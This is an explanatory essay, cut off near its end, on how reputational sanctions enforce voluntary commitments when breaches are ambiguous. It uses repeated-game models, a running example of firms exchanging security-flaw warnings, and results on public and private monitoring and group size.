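# Reputational sanctions and cooperation when breaches of voluntary commitments are ambiguous

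## How reputation enforces promises that no court will

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges the promisor to make. Retailers promise to buy only from factories that meet certain labour standards, and AI developers promise to test their systems for dangerous capabilities. A breach is conduct that falls short of the commitment. No court will order the promisor to perform, so any penalty has to come from people who deal with it, such as customers who buy elsewhere, employees who resign, or partners who stop sharing what they know. A reputational sanction is a loss of trust, trade, staff, support or cooperation that these people impose because they believe a breach took place.

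Observers can be wrong about whether a promise was kept, so a promisor may lose customers despite keeping its word, or lose none after breaking it. When the evidence is unclear or the wording is loose, observers may also disagree, so only some of them impose the sanction. Before asking how much force a promise keeps under these conditions, it helps to understand how reputational sanctions work when everyone can see what happened.

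Economists study the question with repeated games, mathematical models in which players face the same choice many times and can base each decision on what happened before. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys this work and opens with real cases: parents in western Kenya who pay for village schools, borrowers in two shantytowns of Lima, and sellers on eBay, where courts step in only for the worst misconduct and sellers depend on their ratings. Some AI researchers have taken up the same problem. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treats reputation as one of several ways to make a commitment credible, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists trouble with commitment and trust among seven factors that can make groups of AI systems fail.

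### One promise between two parties

Suppose that two software firms, A and B, now and then come across security flaws in each other's products. Each publicly promises to warn the other promptly of any serious flaw it finds. A warning costs the sender 1, mostly in engineers' time, and is worth 3 to the receiver. Call the cost c and the benefit b, so that c = 1 and b = 3. To keep things simple, let each firm have one flaw to report every month. The payoffs for a month, with A's first, are these:

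| | B warns | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A warns | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A stays silent | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the firms meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and the promise has no force. A saves 1 by staying silent, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both stay silent and get 0 when they could have had 2 each.

Now suppose the exchange repeats every month with no fixed end. Each firm weights next month's payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so at δ = 0.9 a payoff of 1 next month is worth 0.9 today. δ can also reflect the chance that the relationship lasts another month, so a firm that expects to leave the business soon has a low δ even if its managers are patient.

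Let both firms follow a trigger strategy, a plan to cooperate until evidence of a breach appears and then to withdraw cooperation. In its harshest form the withdrawal is permanent. A firm that keeps its promise then gets 2 every month, which adds up to

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

A firm that breaks its promise gets 3 in the month of the breach, because it receives a warning and sends none, and 0 in every month after that. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

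2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 3δ, so δ ≥ 1/3. In general, the same steps turn (b − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ b into δ ≥ c/b. At δ = 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 20 and breaking it is worth 3. At δ = 0.25, keeping the promise is worth only about 2.67, so the firm does better to cheat.

Wolitzky's form of the condition, which is easier to apply to other cases, is that the one-off gain from a breach must not exceed δ / (1 − δ) times the loss it causes in each later month. In this game the gain is 1 and the monthly loss is 2, so 1 ≤ 2δ / (1 − δ), which again gives δ ≥ 1/3.

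The injured firm must also be willing to carry out the threat. In this example A is willing, because once it expects silence from B, sending a warning would lower its payoff by 1 and bring nothing in return. But the two firms could just as well have expected silence from the start, and then neither would ever have had a reason to send a warning. Exchanging warnings under this threat and never sending any are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. A family of results called the folk theorem generalises this. If players are patient and see one another's conduct, repetition can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold it to. Repetition therefore makes it possible for firms to keep such promises, but whether they do depends on what they expect of each other.

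*The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral 2005) uses an example about loans to show that cooperation has to be worthwhile in the worst month, not just in an average one. The same is true in the running game. If a warning lowers a firm's payoff by 0.5 in half of all months and by 1.5 in the other half, the average payoff from cooperation is still 2. But in a month when the reduction is 1.5, the firm gains 1.5 by staying silent, so cooperation requires 1.5 ≤ 2δ / (1 − δ), or a δ of at least 3/7 (about 0.43). A firm with a lower δ may therefore break its promise in those months, even if it would keep it in the others.

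Cabral's other complication is that a firm can avoid the sanction altogether by cheating, dissolving and returning under a new name, unless a fresh start costs something. With the numbers used here, a new name must cost at least c/δ, about 1.11 at δ = 0.9, for the old name to be worth protecting.

### Reputation as a punishment and reputation as a belief

Economists use the word "reputation" for two different mechanisms. Cabral distinguishes between expecting someone "to do something" and believing someone "to be something". The trigger strategy involves the first. B expects a warning because both firms are following a plan under which silence ends the exchange, and "losing one's reputation" means that the plan has turned to punishment. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) points out that in such a model, a long record of kept promises does not make a firm any more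 likely to keep the next one than it was at the start.

That fits poorly with ordinary experience, in which a long record matters. Models of reputation as a belief explain this by assuming that observers do not know what type of promisor they are facing. Most promisors weigh costs and benefits each time, but a few may keep their word regardless. Each act is then evidence about the promisor's type, so an opportunist has a reason to act like someone who always keeps their word.

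Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed how little doubt is needed for reputation to matter. Their example is about toughness, but the same logic applies to honesty. A chain store faces a series of possible rivals, one after another. If a rival enters its market, the chain can start a price war, which costs it 1, or give way and get 0. If the rival stays out, the chain earns more than 1. Reinhard Selten had shown that the chain can't scare off later rivals by fighting early ones if everyone knows which rival is last. The chain has no reason to fight the last rival, since there is nobody left to scare off. That rival therefore enters whatever happened before, which removes the reason to fight the one before it, and so on back to the first. The exchange of warnings between A and B would break down in the same way if both firms knew its final month.

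Kreps and Wilson then let the rivals suspect that the chain might enjoy a fight. Suppose the rivals put the chance of this at one in ten, and each gains one half by entering if the chain gives way and loses one half if it fights. In the equilibrium they describe, all rivals stay out until only three are left, so 97 out of a hundred never enter. An ordinary chain, which does not enjoy fighting, would certainly fight any of the first 96 at a loss, because after a single retreat the remaining rivals would know it was ordinary and would all enter. It would fight the 97th with a probability of about 78 per cent, which is still enough to keep that rival out.

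In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) proved a general result about a long-lived player who faces a sequence of opponents, each of whom plays once but has seen all earlier play. Suppose the opponents give some positive probability, however small, to the long-lived player always taking the action it would most like to commit to. If the long-lived player is patient enough, its payoff in every equilibrium is then close to what it would have earned with a binding commitment. This rules out the low-payoff outcomes for that player that the folk theorem allows alongside cooperation.

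An example from Mailath and Samuelson shows why. A firm chooses between high and low effort, and each of its customers chooses between a customised product, which is worth buying only if the firm chooses high effort, and a standard one. When a customer buys the customised product, the firm gets 2 from high effort and 3 from low effort, as in the running game. When she buys the standard product, it gets 0 from high effort. Suppose customers initially see a 1 per cent chance that the firm is committed, meaning that it always chooses high effort. A customer buys the standard product only if she puts the chance of high effort at one half or less. If she then sees high effort, Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability given new evidence) at least doubles the probability that the firm is committed. Six doublings raise that probability from 1 to 64 per cent, which is above one half, so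 a firm that always chooses high effort can meet at most six customers who buy the standard product. Even if those six come first, the firm's average payoff is at least 2δ⁶, which is about 1.06 at δ = 0.9 and 1.88 at δ = 0.99.

But the promisor needs a chance to show its type. If a wary customer declines to buy, the firm cannot demonstrate its effort, and Mailath and Samuelson show that its payoff can then remain at 0. They also report that such a reputation eventually wears off when observers see conduct only through noisy signals. An opportunist can occasionally fall short without certain detection, but in the very long run the signals reveal its type, so the benefit of the reputation comes in the earlier years.

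A trigger strategy requires observers to switch from cooperation to punishment on the same evidence. If reputation is instead a belief, each observer can revise her opinion at her own pace, and the promisor loses only the partners who have changed their minds.

### When strangers do the punishing

Most promisors deal with many parties, and a breach usually injures only a few of them. The sanction therefore has little weight unless people the breach did not harm join in. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) studied when they would. In a large-group version of the running game, members are paired at random each round. Each member sees only what its own partner does and never learns who the partner is. Cooperation can still survive if everyone helps until a partner refuses to help them, and then refuses everyone from that point on. A member who breaches gains 1 today,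 but the victim then refuses its next partner, who refuses another, until the refusals reach the member who started them. The number of refusers roughly doubles each round at first, so in a group of a thousand, more than half have stopped helping after about ten rounds.

Punishment spreads through the group only if members who are refused help go on to refuse others, but they have a reason not to. They still benefit while nearly everyone else cooperates, and they can slow the collapse by continuing to help. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison 1994) addresses this problem by making the punishment milder. In one version, the group restarts cooperation from time to time on a public random signal, with the odds set so that a member who has seen only cooperation is indifferent between helping and starting a collapse. Refusing becomes more attractive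 as more of the others refuse, so a member who has already met a refusal prefers to pass it on. The arrangement does not require members to be extremely patient, and cooperation can survive a small number of accidental refusals.

Collective punishment breaks down when a few people never help anyone. Wolitzky reports a result of his with Takuo Sugaya: if each member has some small, independent chance of being such a person, cooperation almost disappears once the group is large enough, no matter how patient the rest are. An opportunist who never helps makes the group look as if it contained one more of these people, and in a large group nobody can tell the difference. The threat of punishing everybody therefore doesn't deter anyone, and the group has to sanction individuals, which requires information about them. Gossip can supply that information, and so can the labels in Kandori's other result,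 where each member carries a mark, such as a licence or a standing, that the community revises after every act. Merchants in medieval Europe built institutions to supply it. Small groups already have this information, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, describe exclusion as a powerful threat where members can observe one another accurately.

Information does not by itself give anyone a reason to act on it. A state can tax people to pay for its police, but Posner and Rasmusen (1999) observe in *Creating and Enforcing Norms* that people who enforce a norm have to bear the burden voluntarily. On eBay, that burden was the risk of retaliation. Wolitzky cites a study of transactions from 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers still rated each other, in which sellers tended to rate a buyer shortly after the buyer had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. This gave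 buyers with a just complaint an incentive to keep quiet. In 2008 eBay began allowing only sellers to be rated, probably for this reason.

Social ties seem to make people more willing to punish. Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty read the minutes of school committees in western Kenya and found that committees in ethnically mixed areas put less pressure on parents who had fallen behind with their fees. Schools in those areas were also worse funded. The comparison alone cannot prove that weaker sanctions caused the lower funding, but it is consistent with experiments in Kampala, where people favoured members of their own ethnic group only when the recipient could see who was giving.

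Members may also hesitate to punish because it could damage their own reputation. In the running game, refusing to help a known breacher saves the refuser 1, but the refusal may look bad to a third party. Suppose that each member's public record shows only whether the member helped, and nothing about the partner. Helping costs 1 whoever the partner is. If a refusal on the record costs the refuser more than 1 in lost future help, members will help everyone, including breachers, and if it costs less than 1, they will help no one. No size of penalty gives them a firm reason to help honest partners and refuse breachers.

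Wolitzky shows that the difficulty goes away if the record includes what both members did in each meeting. Members can then keep a good reputation after refusing to help someone who was also refusing, but lose it if they refuse someone who was helping. Onlookers do not need this detail where punishers can leave the exchange, as when a customer changes supplier. Someone with an honest partner would rather stay and trade, so observers have no reason to mistake leaving for opportunism.

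### Why observers have to agree

A reputational sanction therefore works only if the promisor values the future and others see its conduct, connect it with its name, and have a reason to punish. They must also agree on what counts as a breach. In the models so far, they agree automatically because anyone who meets a refusal recognises it as one.

We can extend the running game to measure how much it matters whether other firms agree that a breach took place. Suppose firm A exchanges warnings with many firms, a different one each month. After A breaches, a share f of them conclude that it did and stop cooperating with A for good, while the rest carry on as before. A still gains 1 from the breach, but its expected loss in each later month is now 2f instead of 2. The condition for keeping the promise becomes 1 ≤ 2fδ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1 / (1 + 2f).

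| Share of partners who conclude that A broke its promise | Smallest δ at which A keeps it |
|---|---|
| All | 0.33 |
| One half | 0.50 |
| One quarter | 0.67 |
| One tenth | 0.83 |

A promisor with a δ of 0.6 would thus keep its word if half of its partners could recognise a breach, but break it if only a quarter could, even though its patience and the size of the harm are the same in both cases.

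Disagreement can also provoke retaliation. If B stops sending warnings because it believes A broke the promise, but A believes it kept the promise, B's silence looks to A like an unprovoked breach. Under a trigger strategy, A then punishes B, and each firm can sincerely regard itself as the injured party.

### What observers can disagree about

In the earlier example of a promise to warn promptly of any serious flaw, firms A and B may disagree about what happened. For example, criminals might break into B's product through a flaw that B suspects A had known about for months. A replies that its engineers never came across it. A's staff know whether this is true, but B does not. An internal email or a witness would settle the matter.

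The dispute may instead be about what a test result shows. Suppose A admits that one of its automated scans had flagged the code in question, and gives B the output. Both firms now have the same result, but scans of this kind also flag a lot of harmless code, and the firms cannot agree whether this result pointed to a serious flaw or was probably a false alarm. Seeing more of A's emails would not help, because neither firm knows how often the scan is right, and perhaps nobody does yet.

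The firms may also disagree about what the words required. Suppose this time both agree that A found the flaw, saw that it was serious and sent a warning thirty days later. B takes "promptly" to mean within a week, while A meant within the time its engineers usually need to confirm a finding. Evidence about A's conduct or the flaw can't settle this, because the firms disagree about what A promised. They have to either agree on the meaning in advance or accept someone's ruling on it afterwards.

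A single accusation can involve all of these disputes, and accusations that AI companies broke their safety pledges may do so. A promisor under pressure can move to the next defense when one fails, first denying that it knew, then questioning the test, and finally arguing that thirty days was prompt enough.

Loose wording also makes a promisor's actions weaker evidence of its type. Suppose B initially thinks A is equally likely to be an honest firm or an opportunist. If A deliberately conceals a flaw it knows to be serious, which an honest firm would never do, B concludes that A is an opportunist. But if A delays for thirty days, and B thinks six in ten honest firms and nine in ten opportunists would read "promptly" loosely enough to take that long, then by Bayes' rule the probability that A is honest falls only from 50 to 40 per cent.

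## When everyone sees the same unclear evidence

Public monitoring means that all parties see the same evidence about whether a promise was kept, but the evidence may be wrong. The false alarm rate, p, is the probability that the evidence looks like a breach when everyone kept the promise. The detection rate, q, is the probability that the evidence looks like a breach when someone broke the promise.

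### Price wars without cheating

In the classic model of public monitoring, the members of a cartel promise one another to limit output to keep the price high. They have to enforce the promise themselves, and each could profit by secretly producing more. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, assumed that no firm can see what its rivals produce. All of them see the market price, but the price falls both when a member overproduces and when customers happen to buy less.

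The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays at or above it, each firm produces its restricted share. When the price drops below it, every firm switches for a fixed number of periods to the output it would choose if there were no cartel, then returns to its restricted share. The cartel holds if the profit from producing a little more is no greater than the expected loss from making a price war more likely.

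In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Each firm can work out that the others have no reason to, so when the price falls, they all know that demand was weak. They start the price war anyway, because if low prices went unpunished, overproducing would carry no risk and they would all start to do it. As in the running game, each firm is willing to punish if it expects the others to.

Economists had often seen price wars as a sign that a cartel was breaking down, and some concluded that governments had little need to intervene. In Green and Porter's model, however, price wars hold the cartel together. If parties stop cooperating, that is therefore weak evidence that anyone broke a promise.

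Green and Porter thought that the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fitted their assumptions well. In their example, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 per cent of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks, so the cartel cooperates for about forty weeks between price wars and spends a fifth of its time in them. Porter's estimates for the railways were close to these figures. He also found that a well-designed cartel of this kind restricts output a little less than it would to earn the full monopoly profit, which reduces its members' temptation to cheat and lets them manage with fewer or shorter price wars.

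### What false alarms cost

The running game shows how large the waste can be. Suppose firms A and B can no longer check each other's warnings. Each sends a report every month, but either can raise its own payoff by 1 by leaving out the flaw that matters. The payoffs are long-run averages, so a firm cannot tell from one month's losses what its partner did. The only evidence is a public bulletin about break-ins, which looks bad with probability p = 0.1 if both firms kept the promise and q = 0.6 if one of them broke it. As before, δ = 0.9.

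Under the harshest trigger strategy, the exchange ends for good after one bad bulletin. Let V be the total value of the exchange to a firm while it lasts. The firm gets 2 this month, and the exchange survives into the next with probability 1 − p = 0.9, so

V = 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V.

This gives V = 2 / 0.19, or about 10.5, equivalent to a steady 1.05 a month. With perfect evidence, the firms would get 2 a month. False alarms remove nearly half the benefit because one ends the exchange after ten months on average.

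The threat is also much stronger than it needs to be. A breach gains 1 and raises the probability of losing the exchange by 0.5, an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.5 × 10.5, or about 4.7. The firms can therefore afford to overlook most bad bulletins. Suppose they hold a public lottery after each one and end the exchange in only a share x of cases. Then

V = 2 + δ(1 − px)V,

and a firm keeps its promise if

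δ(q − p)xV ≥ 1.

The best x is the smallest one that still deters a breach, which makes δxV equal to 1 / (q − p). Substituting this into the equation for V gives the average monthly payoff:

(1 − δ)V = 2 − p / (q − p) = 2 − 1 / (q/p − 1).

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, the average is 1.8 and x is about 12 per cent. A breach raises the chance of a bad bulletin by 0.5, so each firm must lose 2 on average from a bad bulletin to cancel the gain of 1 from breaching. Honest firms see a bad bulletin in one month out of ten, so they lose an average of 0.2 a month.

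A fixed pause, like the cartel's price war, does almost as well as the lottery. If the firms stop exchanging warnings for two months after every bad bulletin, the average is 1.71. A one-month pause is too short to deter a breach.

The formula gives the best payoff the firms can reach if they follow the same plan and always keep the promise while the exchange is running. It does not include δ, so although the firms need enough patience for the threat to work, patience beyond that does not reduce the waste.

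| False alarm rate p | Detection rate q | q/p | Best average payoff | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 1.88 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | 1.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 6 | 1.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 0 | none |

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, a breach raises the chance of a bad bulletin by only 0.1, so a bad bulletin would have to cost each firm 10 to deter a breach. Even honest firms would get a bad bulletin in three months out of ten and lose 3 a month on average, which is more than the 2 that cooperation brings. Cooperation therefore fails however patient the firms are. In this game it requires q/p to be above 1.5, or above b / (b − c) for other costs and benefits.

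The ratio determines how much the firms waste, but cooperation also requires breaches to show up in the evidence often enough. Rates of 0.01 and 0.06 have the same ratio as 0.1 and 0.6, yet at δ = 0.9 they cannot support cooperation, because the penalty, even if it is a permanent end to the exchange, is too unlikely to deter a breach.

Vague wording is harmful because it brings the two rates closer together. If a firm promises to act "promptly" instead of "within seven days", honest delays are more likely to look like breaches, which raises p, and deliberate delays are more likely to pass as reasonable, which lowers q. If six in ten honest firms and nine in ten opportunists take thirty days, as in the earlier example, the ratio is exactly 1.5, and punishment based on such delays would cancel out the entire benefit of cooperation.

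Reducing false alarms can raise the best payoff more than catching more breaches does. When p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, the best payoff is 1.80. Raising q by half, to 0.9, increases it to 1.88, while cutting p by half, to 0.05, increases it to 1.91.

### Evidence that identifies who broke the promise

In these examples a bad bulletin hurts both firms, because it does not show which of them was at fault. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) studies the same difficulty in a business partnership. Two partners choose how hard to work, and each sees only whether the venture succeeded that period. With the paper's illustrative cost of effort, each partner would get about 0.36 per period if both chose the best joint effort, and 0.27 if they played only once. Repetition can raise their average to at most 0.30, however patient they are. They can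 reach it by working harder than is efficient, which makes success certain, so a failure would prove that someone had shirked.

The waste can disappear if the evidence concerns each party separately. Suppose A and B each have their own bulletin, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, and a firm whose bulletin looks bad pays the other 2. A breach raises the expected payment by 0.5 × 2 = 1, which cancels the gain from breaching. Honest firms also have to pay sometimes, but on average each receives as much as it pays, so both keep the full 2 a month. Both can see whether a payment arrived and can end the exchange if it did not. At δ = 0.9 the future exchange is worth 18, so a firm would rather pay 2 than lose it. Even p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, which could not support any cooperation when the firms shared one bulletin, are now good enough. The payment then has to be 10, but firms would still make it because it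 is well below 18.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved the general result, a folk theorem for public monitoring, in 1994. If the evidence is detailed enough to distinguish one party's deviations from another's, patient players can come close to full cooperation, even without paying each other. When A's bulletin looks bad, for example, B can skip some warnings while A keeps sending them. A loses 3 from each skipped warning and B gains only 1, so some waste remains at δ = 0.9. More patient firms can leave these debts unsettled for longer, and false alarms against A and B then tend to cancel out.

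Radner and colleagues point out that the problem is easier when only one side's conduct is hard to observe. A party whose effort is uncertain needs a reward after good results as well as a punishment after bad ones. If both parties need a reward at once, there may be nobody to provide it, but if only one does, the other can provide it out of its own payoff, as an employer can with a bonus. A company that makes a promise to its customers is in a similar position if the customers can gain something, such as a refund, when the evidence goes against the company.

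Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, applied the 1994 theorem to industry groups whose members voluntarily tell one another about attacks and security weaknesses, a case much like the running example. In one version of their model, a firm that discloses loses L and every other member gains G. With N firms, this is a prisoner's dilemma if G is more than L / (N − 1). The paper shows that a public rating of each firm's reports, even an imperfect one, meets the theorem's conditions, so sufficiently patient firms can sustain disclosure. Concealing everything also remains an equilibrium.

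How patient the parties must be depends on the evidence. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a limit that holds in every equilibrium:

gain from a breach ≤ √( δ / (1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ).

Detectability measures how much a breach changes the distribution of the evidence. For a bulletin about one firm, it equals (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)), which is about 2.8 when p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, but only about 0.05 when p = 0.3 and q = 0.4. If the variance stays the same, halving detectability doubles the δ / (1 − δ) needed to resist the same temptation.

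These calculations assume that the parties know p and q, but often they do not. Two firms may disagree, for example, about how reliable a security scan is. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, give conditions under which a folk theorem still holds. Uncertainty about the rates does not rule out cooperation, provided the parties can still use the evidence to tell the relevant possibilities apart.

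### Waiting for more evidence

When the evidence cannot show who was at fault, the firms can still reduce the waste by judging several months together. Suppose the shared bulletin appears every two months, and the firms punish only if both months' results look bad. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, this happens to honest firms with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and a breach in one of the two months raises the probability to 0.06. The punishment now has to cost 20, because 0.05 × 20 = 1. But honest firms rarely face it, so its expected cost is 0.2 every two months instead of every month, and the average payoff rises from 1.8 to about 1.9. Breaking the promise in both months is also unprofitable, since that raises the probability of punishment to 0.36.

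This plan requires more patience. At δ = 0.9, a firm would lose only about 15 if the whole exchange ended two months from now, which is less than 20. The firms would also have to act on a few bulletins with just one bad result, and their average would be 1.86. At δ = 0.95, the exchange is valuable enough for the plan to work as described.

The firms also must not see the first month's result early. If they learned that it looked clean, they would know that no punishment could follow, and both could break the promise in the second month.

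Faster reporting can make cooperation harder. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares the effects of lowering the interest rate, shortening the intervals between decisions, and reporting the evidence sooner. With perfect evidence, the three changes have the same effect. With imperfect evidence, lowering the interest rate always increases the scope for cooperation, but the other two changes always reduce it when the interest rate is low.

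### Why large groups do worse

Shared evidence becomes less useful as it covers more parties. Suppose that N firms make the promise and a single bulletin reports only whether any of them appears to have broken it. A firm that keeps the promise has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to break it, and a firm that breaks it has a 60 per cent chance. As before, keeping the promise brings 2 a month if everyone does so, a breach gains 1, and a punishment ends the exchange for all.

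With two firms, p is about 0.10, q is 0.62, and the best average payoff is 1.81. With ten firms, p is 0.40 and q is 0.75, because in many months some honest member sets off the alarm, and the best average payoff falls to 0.84. With fifteen firms, q/p drops just below 1.5 and cooperation is impossible, even though the evidence about each firm is as good as before.

Results of this kind are called anti-folk theorems. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, borrowed a measure from computer science, differential privacy, which limits how much published data can reveal about any one person. Suppose that a change in one player's conduct can alter the probability of any public event by at most a factor of e^ε (roughly 1 + ε when ε is small) plus a small amount γ. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the fear of punishment can deter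 a one-period gain of at most

δ / (1 − δ) × (ε + γ).

Payoffs in the running game range from −1 to 3, so the gain from a breach is 0.25 on this scale. If ε = 0.001, γ = 0 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.009, and a firm would send its warnings at most 3.6 per cent of the time. Pai and colleagues show that ε and γ naturally become small in large groups, for example when the public sees an average of everyone's conduct plus some random error.

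Group size does less harm when the amount of information grows with it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, first consider a group in which a public alarm goes off if and only if someone breaks the promise. This yes-or-no signal is enough for a group of any size, because each member knows that a breach would set it off. But if each member has even a small independent chance of slipping by accident, the amount of information needed, in bits, grows in proportion to the number of members. If the group relies on a signal with a fixed number of possible values, 1 / (1 − δ) has to grow at least in proportion to the size of the group. A rating for each member, as on eBay, avoids this problem because every new member adds a new source of information.

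In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, random audits reveal each member's actual result to the public with a fixed probability every period. These audits do nearly as well as any other way of supplying the same amount of information. Punishing everybody together does far worse. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that for such punishments to sustain cooperation, 1 / (1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, would have to grow exponentially with the size of the group, which in practice rules them out for large groups.

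Their example of a large group that works is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel with more than 7,000 members. It monitors each producer's sales, and those who break its rules can have their syrup impounded or be fined, and can eventually lose their farms. Unlike reputational sanctions, these penalties are backed by law, but they target the producer who broke the rules without disrupting other members' trade.

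## When each observer judges separately

A public bulletin can be wrong, but everyone who might punish a breach sees the same bulletin, so they can act together when it looks bad. Often there is no bulletin. One customer reads a leaked memo, another talks to a former employee, and a third runs her own test. Under private monitoring, each party sees or judges its own evidence and does not know what the others concluded. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the complexity of such games to this lack of common information. Better evidence does not always help, because an observer who is fairly sure of a breach may still doubt that anyone else will act on it.

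### Two observers

Suppose firms B and C both rely on a promise by A, and at the end of each month they each decide whether to suspend dealings with A. If both suspend, A has to make amends, which is worth 1 to each of them after costs. If only one suspends, A can manage without it, and that firm loses 1. A firm that keeps dealing with A gets 0. Each firm therefore wants to suspend only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

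A breaks the promise in 5 per cent of months. B and C investigate separately, and each reaches the right conclusion 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. In 1,000 months there are 50 breaches, of which B notices 45. B also wrongly sees a breach in 95 of the 950 honest months, so it sees a breach in a total of 140 months. C also sees a breach in about 50 of those 140 months, made up of 40.5 of the 45 real breaches and 9.5 of the 95 false ones. When B sees a breach, it should therefore put the chance that C saw one too at only 36 per cent, and it carries on as before.

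With 99 per cent accuracy the figure rises to 83 per cent, and both firms are willing to suspend. But if the threat is so credible that everyone expects A to keep its promise, B has to treat any sign of a breach as its own error. C would then see a breach only by making a separate error, which has a probability of 10 per cent if C is right 90 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent if C is right 99 per cent of the time. So B ignores what it saw, C would do the same, and A can break its promise without being punished.

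| How often A breaks the promise | Chance that C saw a breach if B did, at 90% accuracy | The same, at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of months | 65% | 95% |
| 5% | 36% | 83% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% |
| Never | 10% | 1% |

In this example, B and C are willing to act only if A breaks its promise at least as often as they make mistakes, so their threat can make breaches rare but cannot eliminate them.

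B and C could instead rely on a single auditor, who is also right 90 per cent of the time and publishes the verdict. If A breaks its promise in 5 per cent of months, an adverse verdict is correct only 32 per cent of the time, no better than B's own reading. But each knows the other has seen the verdict, so they can suspend together even if they both expect A to comply. They still lose something from false alarms, as with any shared evidence. Agreement therefore matters separately from accuracy. A public auditor who is wrong 10 per cent of the time can support a threat that two private investigators cannot, even if each investigator is wrong only 1 per cent of the time.

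### When a bad sign looks like an accident

Jehiel and Samuelson (2021) explain in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* that the ordinary trigger strategy has no counterpart under private monitoring, however precise the evidence. A player who sees a bad signal in the first period will attribute it to chance and keep cooperating. Knowing this, the other player can cheat in that period.

*Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and van Damme, 1997) works through a case where two traders exchange fruit twice. In the first round, each can send good fruit or cheaper bad fruit. Good fruit sometimes spoils on the way, and neither trader sees what the other received. In the second round, neither has a reason to send good fruit, but trading bad fruit is still better than staying at home if the other trader turns up. Suppose good fruit costs 1 more to send than bad fruit, and in the second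 round each trader gets 3 from trading, 1 from staying at home and 0 from turning up alone.

The traders could agree to meet again only if both first shipments arrived in good condition. If each could see both shipments, this would work, because cheating would save 1 and lose 2. But suppose each sees only the shipment it receives, and 10 per cent of good fruit spoils. A trader who trusts the other and receives bad fruit will assume it spoiled. The other probably received good fruit and will turn up, so trading again brings 2.7 on average, against 1 for staying at home. The trader will therefore turn up even after receiving bad fruit, so cheating no longer puts the second meeting at risk.

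Honest trade is easier to sustain if the same weather tends to spoil both shipments. With these payoffs, a trader who receives bad fruit will stay at home if the chance that the other trader also received bad fruit is at least two-thirds. More spoilage can help by raising that chance. At a correlation of 0.6 between the two shipments, the chance is 64 per cent if a tenth of the fruit spoils and 68 per cent if a fifth does, so only the less reliable transport supports honest trade.

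Without enough correlation, the threat is credible only if the traders sometimes cheat. Bad fruit is then evidence that the sender cheated and will stay at home, expecting to be punished. With these numbers, each trader would have to cheat about half the time in the first round, even if fruit almost never spoiled. Bhaskar and van Damme show that a public coin toss can reduce this cheating by letting the traders forgive some apparent breaches together. If the toss leads them to stay at home in 55 per cent of such cases and trade in the rest, the share of honest first shipments rises to about 91 per cent when spoilage is very rare.

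A promise to customers raises the same difficulty. If a seller always provides good quality, a customer who gets a faulty product should blame bad luck and buy again. Her threat to leave is credible only if she thinks the seller may have cheated.

Real observers often do think so. In Jehiel and Samuelson's own model, players form their expectations from a record of past relationships, some of which were too short for cooperation to be worthwhile. The record shows what people did but not what evidence they had, and players sort past situations into a few broad classes, such as those with and without an earlier defection. They therefore expect some partners to cheat even after a clean history, and they stop cooperating after enough bad signals. This expectation is inaccurate for their own relationship, but it makes them willing to punish. Real observers can meet this condition more easily than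 they can reason as exactly as the other models require.

### Evidence that is almost shared

In *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, Mailath and Morris (2006) extend a result they published in 2002 about evidence that is private but nearly public. They assume that each party can translate what it saw into one of a few verdicts and be almost certain that the others reached the same one. Firms that separately read the same inspection report might come close to meeting this assumption.

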